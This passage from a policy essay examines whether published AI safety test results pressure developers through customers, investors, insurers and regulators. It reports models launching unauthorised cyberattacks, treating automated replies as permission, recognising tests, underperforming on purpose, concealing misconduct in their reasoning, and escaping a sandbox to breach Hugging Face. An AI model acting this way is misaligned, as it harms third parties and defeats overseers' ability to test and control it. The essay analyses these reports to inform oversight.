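- What was the typical score, how uncertain is it, and how did it change under other conditions?
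- How well do people do on the same test? If nobody measured this, what other comparison is there?
- What does the developer conclude about the risk, what evidence would prove it wrong, how long did its staff have to consider the results before release, and did anyone disagree?

McCaslin and colleagues accept that some details would help an attacker. They recommend that the developer leave these out of the public report, show them to an independent body such as a government institute, and publish a statement from that body.

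In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) put more emphasis on the people who run the test. They ask evaluators to justify their methods and state their assumptions and limitations. They also want the report to cover who the evaluators are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and whether anyone independent reviewed the work.

Staufer and colleagues then scored 20 reports on frontier models, published between 2023 and 2025, from 0 for no information to 2 for full information. The average was 0.86. Reports did best on stating the limitations of the tests, at 1.30, and on describing what the evaluators had tested, at 1.25. They averaged only 0.15 on how evaluators were selected and paid, and 0.35 on access and resources, so readers could seldom tell how much the developer had let the evaluator see.

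How much a result shows can depend on how much time and access the evaluator had. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage before its release. OpenAI discloses that Apollo had three days, and could read the model's reasoning at high speed on only two of them. Finding no problems in three days is weaker evidence of safety than finding none in three months.

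Both proposals assess how a test is reported, not the test itself. Under Staufer and colleagues' scoring, a report gets full marks for review if it states that it had no outside review and justifies the omission. A developer could satisfy either standard by describing a poor test very well. But an expert could at least see from that description what was wrong with the test, which is often impossible when the report gives only a percentage.

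### The GPT-6 Astra result

A test that AISI published on September 28, 2026 shows how much these details matter. AISI's one-line summary is that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack targets software in order to reach the people who rely on it.

AISI had recently seen misconduct by models during testing. In July it ran a hacking exercise 122 times across several models. It reports that in 10 of those runs, a model acted without permission against real people or organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

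For the September result, AISI gave each model a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the responses to its actions, so no real system was at risk. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of the exercise in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 in none. The cyber classifiers that normally block such activity were off.

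A reader can infer that GPT-6 Astra completed such attacks more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol in this test. A gap of that size is unlikely to be chance, and the same team ran the same test on both models. The 29.2% is much harder to interpret by itself. AISI deliberately designed the situation to encourage rule-breaking, so the bank should not expect its email assistant to attack people at that rate.

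The figure also varied widely with small changes to the test. OpenAI's system card, published more than three weeks earlier, includes AISI's results from the same kind of test. GPT-6 Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. Help Net Security does not explain why the later figure was 29.2% rather than 12%. AISI may have changed the scenarios or the model's settings between the two tests.

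For a customer, the fall from 12% to 0.4% is probably the most useful finding, because it suggests that clear limits in the instructions prevent most of the misconduct. The 0.4% comes from two cases in 500 runs, so the true rate in the same test could plausibly be between about 0.05% and 1.4%.

The headline figure also reflects both a model's inclination to attack and its ability to do so. AISI counts an attack as complete only if the model attempts it and succeeds, so GPT-5.6 Sol may have scored better partly because it is less skilled at hacking. Skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since AISI found that GPT-6 Astra engaged in various kinds of unsanctioned attack activity at a higher rate than Sol.

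GPT-6 Astra behaved better than the two older models in that it often asked for permission before attacking, which they never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A company could have stopped some of these attacks by having staff answer the requests, but not if it left the model running unattended overnight.

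The result also doesn't show how often an attack would succeed against the product OpenAI sells. AISI noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour. To know how well they block it, a reader would need results from the same test with the classifiers on. Bowen and colleagues ask for these missing results.

GPT-6 Astra is also not necessarily less trustworthy than GPT-5.6 Sol in general. OpenAI calls it better aligned, meaning that it more reliably acts as its developer intends, and has its own tests to support this. In one, OpenAI planted a tempting but unauthorised target beside very hard hacking problems. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the target in 55.4% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In another, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Its monitor flagged seriously misaligned behaviour 34 times for GPT-6 Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6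 Sol.

Both rankings could be correct, because a model might have learned to leave a planted target alone and still treat an open internet connection as something it may use. OpenAI cautions that the planted-target test provides limited evidence about other tasks. It also deserves credit for including AISI's earlier, unflattering figures in the same document, since OpenAI's tests alone would have given readers the opposite ranking from AISI's.

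### When a model can recognise a test

Testing relies on the assumption that a model will behave in use as it did in the test. This assumption failed for Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and temporarily switched to a cleaner mode. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) warns that an advanced AI model could do something similar without anyone having programmed it to. The model would only need to respond differently to signs of a test. Like the cars, it would not need to be conscious or have real desires.

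They use the example of a coding assistant that has a 50% chance of being misaligned, which here means that it would plant security flaws in the code it writes. Suppose a misaligned assistant would do this in a fraction *p* of its tasks, whether or not they were tests. An aligned assistant never does it. After *N* tests without a single flaw, the odds that the assistant is misaligned are:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup> to 1

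With *p* at 1% and 1,000 tests, the odds are below 1 in 20,000, so a clean record is excellent evidence.

Now suppose that the misaligned assistant recognises a fraction *r* of the tests and behaves perfectly in those. The odds become:

(1 − *p*(1 − *r*))<sup>*N*</sup> to 1

If the assistant recognises half the tests, the odds are about 1 to 150, which is still reassuring. If it recognises 90% of them, the odds are only about 1 to 2.7. If it recognises every test, the odds stay at 1 to 1, and the developer has learned nothing from the thousand clean results. Even this calculation overstates the evidence for safety, because it treats each test as a separate chance to catch the assistant. A model that recognises one test in a series would probably recognise others like it.

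Nobody knows the value of *r* for a real model, but there is evidence that it is not negligible. Apollo found that at one high reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, GPT-6 Astra's figure was 50.6%. Given these figures and the short testing period, Apollo believes the low rates of misbehaviour it observed are not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

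These percentages are only a rough guide, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down, or mention the possibility and then behave as it would have anyway. When OpenAI replayed its staff's coding tasks, it tried to allow for this problem by setting aside the tasks in which either model's reasoning showed signs of recognising a test. GPT-6 Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes it less likely that test awareness explains the improvement. But this method can't remove cases in which a model recognised a test without writing that down, and OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less likely than its predecessor's to reveal misconduct.

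A model's awareness that it is being tested usually weakens a good result more than a bad one, because a model has little reason to look worse than it is. One exception is a dangerous-capability test, on which a model might deliberately underperform. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could do this without detection when told to. AISI's supply-chain test may be another exception, because GPT-6 Astra's reasoning often raised the possibility that its surroundings were simulated. AISI acknowledges that if the model attacked only targets it had correctly identified as fake, the result would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. But AISI also points out that in earlier incidents, other developers' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated and then went ahead.

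### Weaknesses in common safety tests

Safety tests would still have other problems even if models could never recognise them. Anthropic described several in a research paper on November 13, 2026. According to the newspaper Business Standard, Anthropic argues that tests built on single questions and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves in real conversations.

For example, a user might ask for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative, then gradually turn the conversation to planning a romance scam. Each question could look harmless. Anthropic therefore recommends having a second AI model play the user and reply to each answer, and failing the tested model if it responds inappropriately at any point.

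High refusal rates can also be misleading. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on a test that counts refusals, but a person in distress might need sympathy and directions to human help. The better result on a safeguard test is therefore easy to recognise only if the test also penalises unnecessary refusals.

Anthropic also raises doubts about the graders. Developers often use one AI model to grade another's answers. The grader may pass a harmful response because it includes a warning. It may also favour longer answers or models from its own developer. Graders also change over time, and OpenAI gives this as one reason not to compare the scores in its GPT-6 Astra card with those in earlier cards.

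Anthropic has a commercial interest in how the industry measures safety, but these criticisms apply to its own tests as much as to its rivals'. Outsiders can also easily check the criticisms, at least for models sold to the public.

### Differences too large to dismiss

An imperfect test can still distinguish a strong safeguard from a weak one. AISI's first Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, drew on two years of tests across many models. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's announcement of the report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says that AISI's testers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak (a general way around a model's safety rules) for an earlier generation of models, and several hours for a later one, roughly 40 times as long.

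The time it takes to break a safeguard is a crude measure because it depends on who is trying and on luck. But these would have to vary enormously to produce a 40-fold difference alone. The testers had presumably also become more skilled in the meantime, which would make the real improvement larger than the measured one.

AISI also found wide differences between systems' safeguards. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, AISI says the strength of a system's safeguards usually depends on how much effort and money the company has put into them. If so, a developer whose results are much worse than another's could improve them by investing more. Public rankings of safeguards depend on such comparisons.

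If the same evaluator used the same attacks on two models with their normal protections on, the bank from the earlier example could therefore learn something from system cards that reported hijacking rates of 2% and 9%, but not much from rates of 2% and 3%.

Even a large and reliable difference between two systems shows only which one is safer. That may be enough for a customer who has to buy one of them. An official deciding whether either should be on the market needs to know how much harm the safer one could still do, which the comparison doesn't measure. AISI, for example, found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, including the best defended.

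## Whether customers, investors and insurers reward better results

A reliable comparison between two models gives a developer a commercial reason to improve only if people who spend enough to influence the developer see it and act on it. Consumers, business customers, investors and insurers could all do so, but they see different information and worry about different losses.

### Consumers

The state laws require developers to post their reports, but not to show them to people choosing a chatbot. Consumers therefore have to look for safety results themselves, whereas diners in Los Angeles can see a restaurant's hygiene grade at the entrance.

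A consumer who did look would struggle to compare models on safety. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), covers seven well-known models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Almost all the developers published results on the same popular tests of general ability, but only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of nine shared tests of safety, fairness and factual accuracy. Stanford HAI says developers do run their own safety tests but rarely publish results that outsiders can compare. The best-known comparison websites also focus on reasoning, coding and mathematics.

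Consumers can try another chatbot in minutes. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated market with 330 people to test whether consumers would use a comparable score if they had one.

Each participant made 30 decisions about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan or whether a hotel review was genuine. They could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about 10 cents. Good systems were right 90% of the time and poor ones 15%. Based on earlier studies, the researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own.

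The ten systems included three, six or nine poor ones, depending on the group. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score for each system, which was an imperfect guide because a third of the poor systems scored well too. These systems did well on tests, but poor training data made them unreliable in use. If a share λ of the systems is poor, the chance that a high-scoring system is good is:

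(1 − λ) / (1 − λ + λ/3)

| Poor systems among the ten | Good systems among the high scorers | Gain from seeing accuracy scores, per ten decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 of 8 | 36.4 coins |
| 6 | 4 of 6 | 23.8 coins |
| 9 | 1 of 4 | 8.0 coins, not statistically significant |

The largest gain was a little more than one extra correct answer in ten. It came from choosing better systems, since participants who saw the scores delegated about as many decisions as those who did not. If the sellers had earned a fee for each decision, the scores would have moved business from poor systems to good ones without enlarging the market. The argument for publication depends on customers switching in this way. But the scores helped much less when most high-scoring systems were poor, and buyers face the same problem in a market where a weak developer can easily obtain a flattering result.

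A final group of 30 people faced nine poor systems and one good one, but also saw the quality of each system's training data, so they could identify the good one with certainty. They earned far more than people who saw only names. But they handed over only 57.7% of their decisions, even though the good system was much more accurate than most people. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as possible reasons. A developer that proves its product is better may therefore win less business than the proof would justify.

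The experiment tested accuracy and data quality, not catastrophic risk, and a bad choice affected only the person who made it. Participants had passed a comprehension test and could see the scores on the screen as they chose. The results show how buyers respond to information, but because the sellers and prices were fixed, they don't show how developers would respond to buyers' choices.

### Business customers

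Companies have more to lose than individual consumers, and more of them now employ people who could read a system card. According to Stanford HAI, jobs in AI governance grew by 17% in 2025. But 59% of the organisations it surveyed with McKinsey said gaps in knowledge were an obstacle to using AI responsibly.

Companies give some weight to security and safety when they choose AI models. In *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 chief information officers for the venture capital firm a16z. They found that security and cost had become more important relative to accuracy and reliability as reasons for choosing a model. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quotes an earlier survey by Menlo Ventures, another venture firm, in which 46% of organisations named "security and safety considerations" as a reason for moving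 to a new model, followed by price (44%) and performance (42%).

These answers are weaker evidence than they look, because "security" and "safety" cover many things. A bank that cites security may only mean that the developer keeps the bank's data private, which is little evidence of whether a criminal can hijack the model. The percentages are also too close to rank the reasons by importance, and people may report more flattering motives than the ones they act on when they buy.

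In the summer of 2025, Menlo Ventures (2025) surveyed 150 technical decision-makers and concluded that performance drove their choices. Over the previous year, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same developer, 23% had not changed models, and 11% had switched developers. Menlo invests in Anthropic, so its market-share figures may be biased, but it has no obvious reason to understate switching.

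The chief information officers increasingly used published outside benchmarks to draw up a shortlist, then ran their own trials. However, the example Wang and colleagues give is LM Arena, which ranks models by which answers users prefer, not by safety. Buyers could use safety results to draw up a shortlist in the same way if they had an equally convenient table of them.

Many large companies could also act on such a table without finding a new supplier. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, January 2026) reported that 81% of 100 large companies were using or testing three or more families of models. A bank in this position could move its email assistant from one developer to another and keep both contracts. The 11% switching rate in Menlo's survey may therefore understate how much business can move.

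Switching models is becoming harder, though, as companies use AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. One executive in the 2025 survey said that staff had written pages of instructions tuned to OpenAI's models, and that changing models could take a lot of engineering time. In the 2026 survey, 65% of companies preferred to buy from established suppliers where they could. Security-conscious customers may stay with a developer whose results are worse, because rebuilding a working system is also risky.

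The most important gap in the evidence on business customers is that none of these surveys reports how many buyers had read a system card, or how many had changed models because of one.

Even a customer who read a safety assessment might spend too little to influence the developer. The companies in the 2026 survey spent an average of about $7 million a year on language models, often split among several developers. If one such company took its whole budget elsewhere, a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion would lose about 0.014% of that revenue. Many customers, or one exceptionally large one, would have to react to the same result to put financial pressure on the developer.

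### Harms to buyers and harms to other people

A bank has good reason to care whether its AI system leaks account details, deletes records or makes unauthorised payments. After such a failure, the bank would have to repair the damage, compensate its customers and perhaps answer to its regulator. Smaller mistakes can be expensive too. *The coverage gap*, a commentary by aicentral, cites the case of Air Canada, which had to honour a discount that its customer-service chatbot had invented.

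Customers can also suffer when a model ignores the limits they set. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* quotes Anthropic's disclosure that models had been seen "circumventing network and sandbox restrictions, granting themselves permissions they had not been given". A sandbox is a closed environment meant to isolate a program from other systems. Buyers have a direct interest in results on hijacking, data leaks and destructive actions by agents, so these results are the most likely to influence purchases.

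Buyers have much less reason to pay to protect strangers than to protect themselves. Suppose a safer model would save a bank $20,000 a year in expected losses and save outsiders $2 million, because the bank's agent would be less likely to attack someone else's software. If switching costs the bank $100,000, it will stay with the more dangerous model, even though the total benefit is about 20 times the cost. These figures are invented, but the bank would make the same choice whenever switching cost it more than it saved, unless someone made it pay for the harm to others.

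The bank has even less influence over misuse by other customers. If a developer's model would help a terrorist design a weapon, it would still do so after the bank switched to another supplier. Switching helps only if the developer notices, works out why the bank left and strengthens the safeguard. The bank bears the whole cost of switching and receives almost none of the benefit, so a buyer who understands the published result may still ignore it.

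Some safeguards protect both customers and outsiders. An agent that reliably stays within its instructions is less likely to delete a customer's records or break into another company. Customers who demand this reliability for their own protection would also make outsiders safer. But they are unlikely to press as hard for better tests of biological weapons risk, or for better protection of a developer's unreleased models.

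### Purchases and model releases

A safety result can influence a purchase only if it still describes the model on offer when the buyer decides. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May. A practitioner writing on tianpan.co (2026) describes a team that took eleven weeks to choose among four suppliers. At that pace, a team that started when Sonnet 3.7 came out would have finished at about the time Sonnet 4 replaced it.

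The same team signed its contract on a Friday, and the supplier changed the model without notice the following Tuesday. The customer-support agent then sent about 14% of refund requests to the wrong queue, although the supplier had kept its promise on uptime. This is one person's anecdote, so it cannot establish how common the problem is, but it shows that a customer can check a supplier carefully and still receive a different product.

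Frequent releases also give customers more opportunities to act on safety results, which they could consider at each upgrade, even in the middle of a contract. Menlo Ventures reported that 45% of Anthropic's users had adopted Claude 4 Sonnet within a month of Claude 4's release. But a customer who keeps the older model still pays the same developer, so the developer loses much less than if the customer left.

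The bank could make the result matter more by insisting on a contract that names the model version, requires advance notice of changes, and lets the bank leave if a new version does worse on an agreed safeguard test. The developer would then risk losing the bank at every update, rather than only at the annual renewal. The surveys from a16z and Menlo do not report how often customers obtain such terms.

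### Investors

Investors can act faster than most customers. Shareholders in a listed company can sell on any trading day, and a private developer has to persuade investors again whenever it raises money. Investors also employ analysts who could read a long technical report.

Investors appear to reward growth. Anthropic's shares, offered at $83, began trading on November 19, 2026, and closed 17% higher. The analyst quoted in WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) said investors feared a bubble and doubted whether spending on AI would earn a return. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) describes similar worries about spending and debt.

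Before Anthropic's listing, prospective buyers lowered their estimates of its value from as much as $2 trillion to about $1.4 to $1.5 trillion after a company briefing on its finances, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). They lowered them again after a sharp fall in technology shares. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than oversight, but these accounts don't link any change in price to a safety result.

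The June scorecard for Anthropic from the research firm PitchBook (2026) had no separate category for safety. Quality of revenue counted for 25% of the score, efficient use of capital, durable advantages over competitors, and "governance optionality" for 20% each, and independence in computing power for 15%. An analyst could count safety under some of these categories, since a serious accident might drive customers away.

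OpenAI's experience after releasing GPT-6 Astra supports the same conclusion. On September 28, 2026, AISI published its results on the model's unsanctioned attacks. In October, OpenAI told investors that growth had accelerated since the model's launch and that annualised revenue had reached $50 billion, according to a source cited by Reuters and reported in The Paypers. OpenAI may have lost some sales because of AISI's findings, but not enough to prevent rapid growth. Customers may also have bought the model for the same skills that worried AISI.

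Many shareholders will never judge a company's safety. Khaleej Times cites an estimate that index funds would buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year. These funds buy a company's shares because it is in the index, whatever its system cards contain.

Investors' usual sources of information do not help much either. *Quality over Quantity* (2025), from the Social Science Research Council, examined 7,856 AI-related filings on Form 8-K, which US public companies use to announce important events. Nearly all concerned commercial matters, and safety rarely featured, although the study did not analyse the full texts. It proposes a separate heading for AI incidents that materially affect a company, and suggests that a large rise in successful jailbreaks could prompt a company to consider whether it has something to report. Investors would then see a safety measure when it had financial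 consequences, but a danger that affected only people outside the company might still go unreported.

The clearest evidence that investors reward safety would be a fall in a developer's share price after a bad test result, with no other news to explain it. Anthropic has not been listed long enough to provide a useful record. Google has been listed for much longer, but its share price also reflects advertising and many other businesses.

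### Insurers

An insurer that pays for AI accidents has a strong reason to find out which models cause them. It can hire experts, charge more to cover a dangerous model, and reconsider the policy at renewal. In principle, it could influence developers through the policies it sells them, and business customers by charging them less if they use a safer model.

Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report, explains that insurers often base specialist AI policies on simulations of how likely a system is to make errors. Insurers and brokers told the newspaper that such policies could require safeguards as a condition of cover. Under these policies, the reward for better results would depend largely on the insurer's own tests, so a developer could earn it without publishing anything.

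The market for AI insurance is still tiny compared with the risk. Munich Re, which insures other insurers, offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. The head of a specialist AI insurer said that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that nobody sells that much. National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that Anthropic acknowledges in its registration statement that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A developer that could cover a $50 million loss from its own funds has little reason to delay a model to get a cheaper policy of that size.

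Other insurers are preparing to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition, which covers machine-learning systems that can create text, images, audio, video or code. An insurer that used this exclusion would treat the best-defended and worst-defended models the same, so its customers would get no better coverage by choosing a safer one.

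One reason for insurers to exclude AI rather than grade it is that many customers could suffer losses at once. Insurers normally rely on most customers not having accidents at the same time. An executive at the broker Aon, quoted by aicentral, said insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company but feared a fault in a widely used model that led to thousands of claims at once. Better safeguards would make such a fault less likely but no easier to insure. Insurers also doubt that they understand the technology. Futurism's *Insurance Companies Are Terrified to Cover AI* quotes an executive at Mosaic, which declined to cover risks from large language models, calling AI "too much of a black box".

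The exclusions may turn out to be less common than the number of filings suggests. Insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions across 49 states by mid-2026, according to a count cited by Bloomberg Law, which describes their use so far as limited. An expert in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) expected insurers to adopt them rapidly, though their extent might not be clear until renewals came in. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has said it will advise clients to seek cover elsewhere if an insurer imposes an exclusion.

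Some specialist policies cover only a named model used for a stated purpose. This gives the insurer an opportunity to check the model's test results, and the customer a reason to tell the insurer before switching models. A company could also lose its cover by accepting an upgrade. Insurance is a promising source of pressure, but there is little sign so far that it rewards publication. None of these accounts describes an insurer that charges less because a developer has published better safety results.

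### Whether a delay would pay

A simple example shows how large the commercial reward would have to be. Suppose that a developer earns $50 billion a year, and that 10% of this comes from customers who see a particular safety result. If the result is bad, customers who account for 5% of that spending switch to a rival. The developer loses:

$50 billion × 10% × 5% = $250 million a year

Suppose also that fixing the fault would delay the model by four weeks and cost $1 billion. These figures are invented, although the first matches the revenue that OpenAI reportedly described to investors. In the notation introduced with the five premises, *R* is $250 million and *C* is $1 billion, so the developer has no commercial reason to wait. Changing any one of the assumptions far enough would reverse the answer:

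| Change to the example | Reward for fixing the fault | Cost of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | $250 million | $1 billion |
| Customers who see the result provide 50% of revenue | $1.25 billion | $1 billion |
| 25% of the informed customers' spending moves | $1.25 billion | $1 billion |
| The lost customers stay away for five years | $1.25 billion | $1 billion |
| A customer worth $1 billion a year would also leave | $1.25 billion | $1 billion |
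| The repair takes half a week | $250 million | $125 million |

Persuading 25% to switch looks difficult. In Menlo's survey, only 11% of customers changed developers in a year for any reason, so even the 5% in the example is a high estimate. Reaching more customers may be easier, especially if comparison websites and purchasing departments adopt a common safety score.

Keeping customers for longer could matter more than the table suggests, because their spending tends to grow. PitchBook conservatively estimates that Anthropic's existing customers collectively spend 40% more each year. At that rate, $250 million of lost business would grow to $350 million in the second year and $490 million in the third, for a total of $1.09 billion. But this assumes three years of exceptional growth, and customers who already use several developers might return as soon as the developer's next model did better.

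The cost of delay is just as uncertain. Four weeks of revenue at $50 billion a year is about $3.8 billion, so the example assumes the developer loses roughly a quarter of that. It might lose far less, since customers can keep using the previous model, or more if a rival releases a better one in the meantime. A developer that finds the fault early enough may not have to delay at all, so earlier testing could do as much to make improvement worthwhile as a larger reaction from customers.

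Investors alone could change the result of this calculation. The Paypers reports that OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If a bad safety result lowered that valuation by just 0.1%, existing shareholders would lose $1.25 billion on paper. No evidence suggests that investors would react this way to an ordinary test result, but a small change in what they care about could matter more than the choices of thousands of customers.

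### The objection that users gain little

In *AI Model Facts*, Matt Perault of a16z argues that many proposed disclosure rules offer "minimal benefit to end users" while burdening startups, which have fewer lawyers and compliance staff than large companies. He would instead require a short fact sheet with details such as the model's release date, supported languages, the date its training data ends, and results on standard benchmarks. a16z invests both in startups that could bear the costs of disclosure and in a large developer, OpenAI.

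His point about users has some support. Most consumers have little use for a long system card, and Erlei and colleagues' experiment suggests that a short score can help people choose. But the score helped because it was related to the quality participants cared about. The bank could not use a release date and a list of languages to judge whether an attacker could take over its email assistant. Perault's fact sheet could include a standard safeguard test among its benchmarks, which would make it much more useful for this purpose.

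Perault's concern about startups applies less to the laws that states have since passed. California imposes its heaviest duties only on large developers, and the basic report it requires from smaller ones already resembles his fact sheet. He also argues that making companies publish speculative predictions about risk violates the constitutional right to free speech, but that is separate from whether buyers would use the information.

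The benefit to users is also too narrow a test for rules about catastrophic risk, because the victims may never have used the model and its customers may have been satisfied with it.

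## Whether governments, courts, the press and staff act on published results

Customers have little reason to pay for the safety of strangers, but public officials are supposed to protect them. A regulator can fine a developer or order it to stop. Legislators can impose new duties, and a court can treat a published assurance as evidence against the company that gave it. Specialist critics, journalists, employees and rival researchers lack that authority, but they can embarrass a developer, alert officials to a fault or make good engineers reluctant to work for it.

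Many officials, judges, journalists and staff read safety reports as part of their job, so the second of the five premises is more likely to hold for them than for customers. The third is less likely to hold, because officials can usually punish a developer only for breaking a rule, and few rules set a standard that a model must meet.

### Broken commitments and poor results

If a developer honestly reports that attackers got past its model's protections against hacking in 9% of tests, the state AI laws do not make that an offence. But if the developer's published framework had promised to hold back any model with a rate above 5%, and the company released this one anyway, California could fine it for breaking that commitment, although the model would be no more dangerous.

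SB 53's penalty rule, which the legal website Public.Law reproduces as Business and Professions Code section 22757.15, applies when a large developer fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a false or misleading statement forbidden by the act, fails to report a critical safety incident, or fails to follow its own framework. The rule does not penalise a poor test result. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so an outside group that finds a violation has to persuade his office to act.

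A developer can avoid penalties for breaking its commitments by making its model safer or by promising less. Enforcing commitments therefore improves safety only if they are demanding.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the protections for each level of danger. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, and applied the rating as a precaution.

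The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, compared the system card with the framework and accused OpenAI of breaking the new law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The group argued that a High rating in cybersecurity was enough to require special safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. OpenAI said in the system card that it was "activating the associated safeguards", but the group saw no sign that the company had put the misalignment safeguards in place before release.

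OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were needed only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the system card to clarify it. According to the newsletter Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, OpenAI concedes on page 29 of the card that its measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard.

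Even if OpenAI was right about the wording, it still had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It had no definitive test for this, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

The group also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model. This is its most persuasive point, because OpenAI decided what its own promise meant in the same document that announced the release, when the stricter reading would have required more work or a delay. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was not ambiguous.

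California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has not settled the question. His office told Nolan it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. That month Bonta also told Reuters that he was strengthening his office's expertise through an AI oversight programme, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*. The action he has since taken against OpenAI centres on cyberattacks by its models, not on this release.

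The dispute shows that specialists can read a long system card closely and quickly, since the accusation was public within about a week. But they accused OpenAI of breaking a commitment, which did not require showing that the model had failed a test or harmed anyone. OpenAI had exposed itself to the accusation by giving the model a higher danger rating than its evidence strictly required. A less cautious company could have chosen the lower rating and avoided the dispute.

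Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. A developer can write its own safety plan and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and describes it honestly.

### The price of a violation

SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. A developer with OpenAI's reported revenue of $50 billion a year brings in that much in about 10.5 minutes. A company just above the law's $500 million revenue threshold needs about 17.5 hours.

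A developer deciding whether to comply would also allow for the chance that the state never wins a case. If *q* is the probability that it does, and *n* is the number of violations it proves, the expected penalty is at most:

*q* × *n* × $1 million

With a one-in-four chance of losing and four violations, the expected penalty is $1 million. In the earlier example, fixing a fault before release cost the developer $1 billion in delay. Even if the developer were certain to lose, the state would have to prove 1,000 violations for the penalty to match that cost. The penalty rule does not specify how to count violations, so a court might find many in one release, but probably not 1,000.

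Besides the fine, a developer that commits a violation could have to pay lawyers, hand over internal documents and face months of bad headlines. These consequences may worry it more than the fine, but they depend on the attorney general bringing a case.

### What followed the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 a much more serious event fell outside the same law. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in a sandbox, with their usual cyber safeguards turned off. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in the sandbox's only link to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and data. According to OpenAI, the models had inferred that the answers to the test might be stored there. Hugging Face stopped the attack and disclosed it on July 16. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

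KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains why SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. The reporting duty applies to incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Even if the duty had applied, OpenAI would have reported to the state's Office of Emergency Services, not to the public.

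Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on August 3 (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They drew on OpenAI's published account of the incident, Hugging Face's technical report and news stories. Some of the most damaging details in the letter came from Reuters, whose sources said that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests and that an agent had left notes on how to escape OpenAI's controls.

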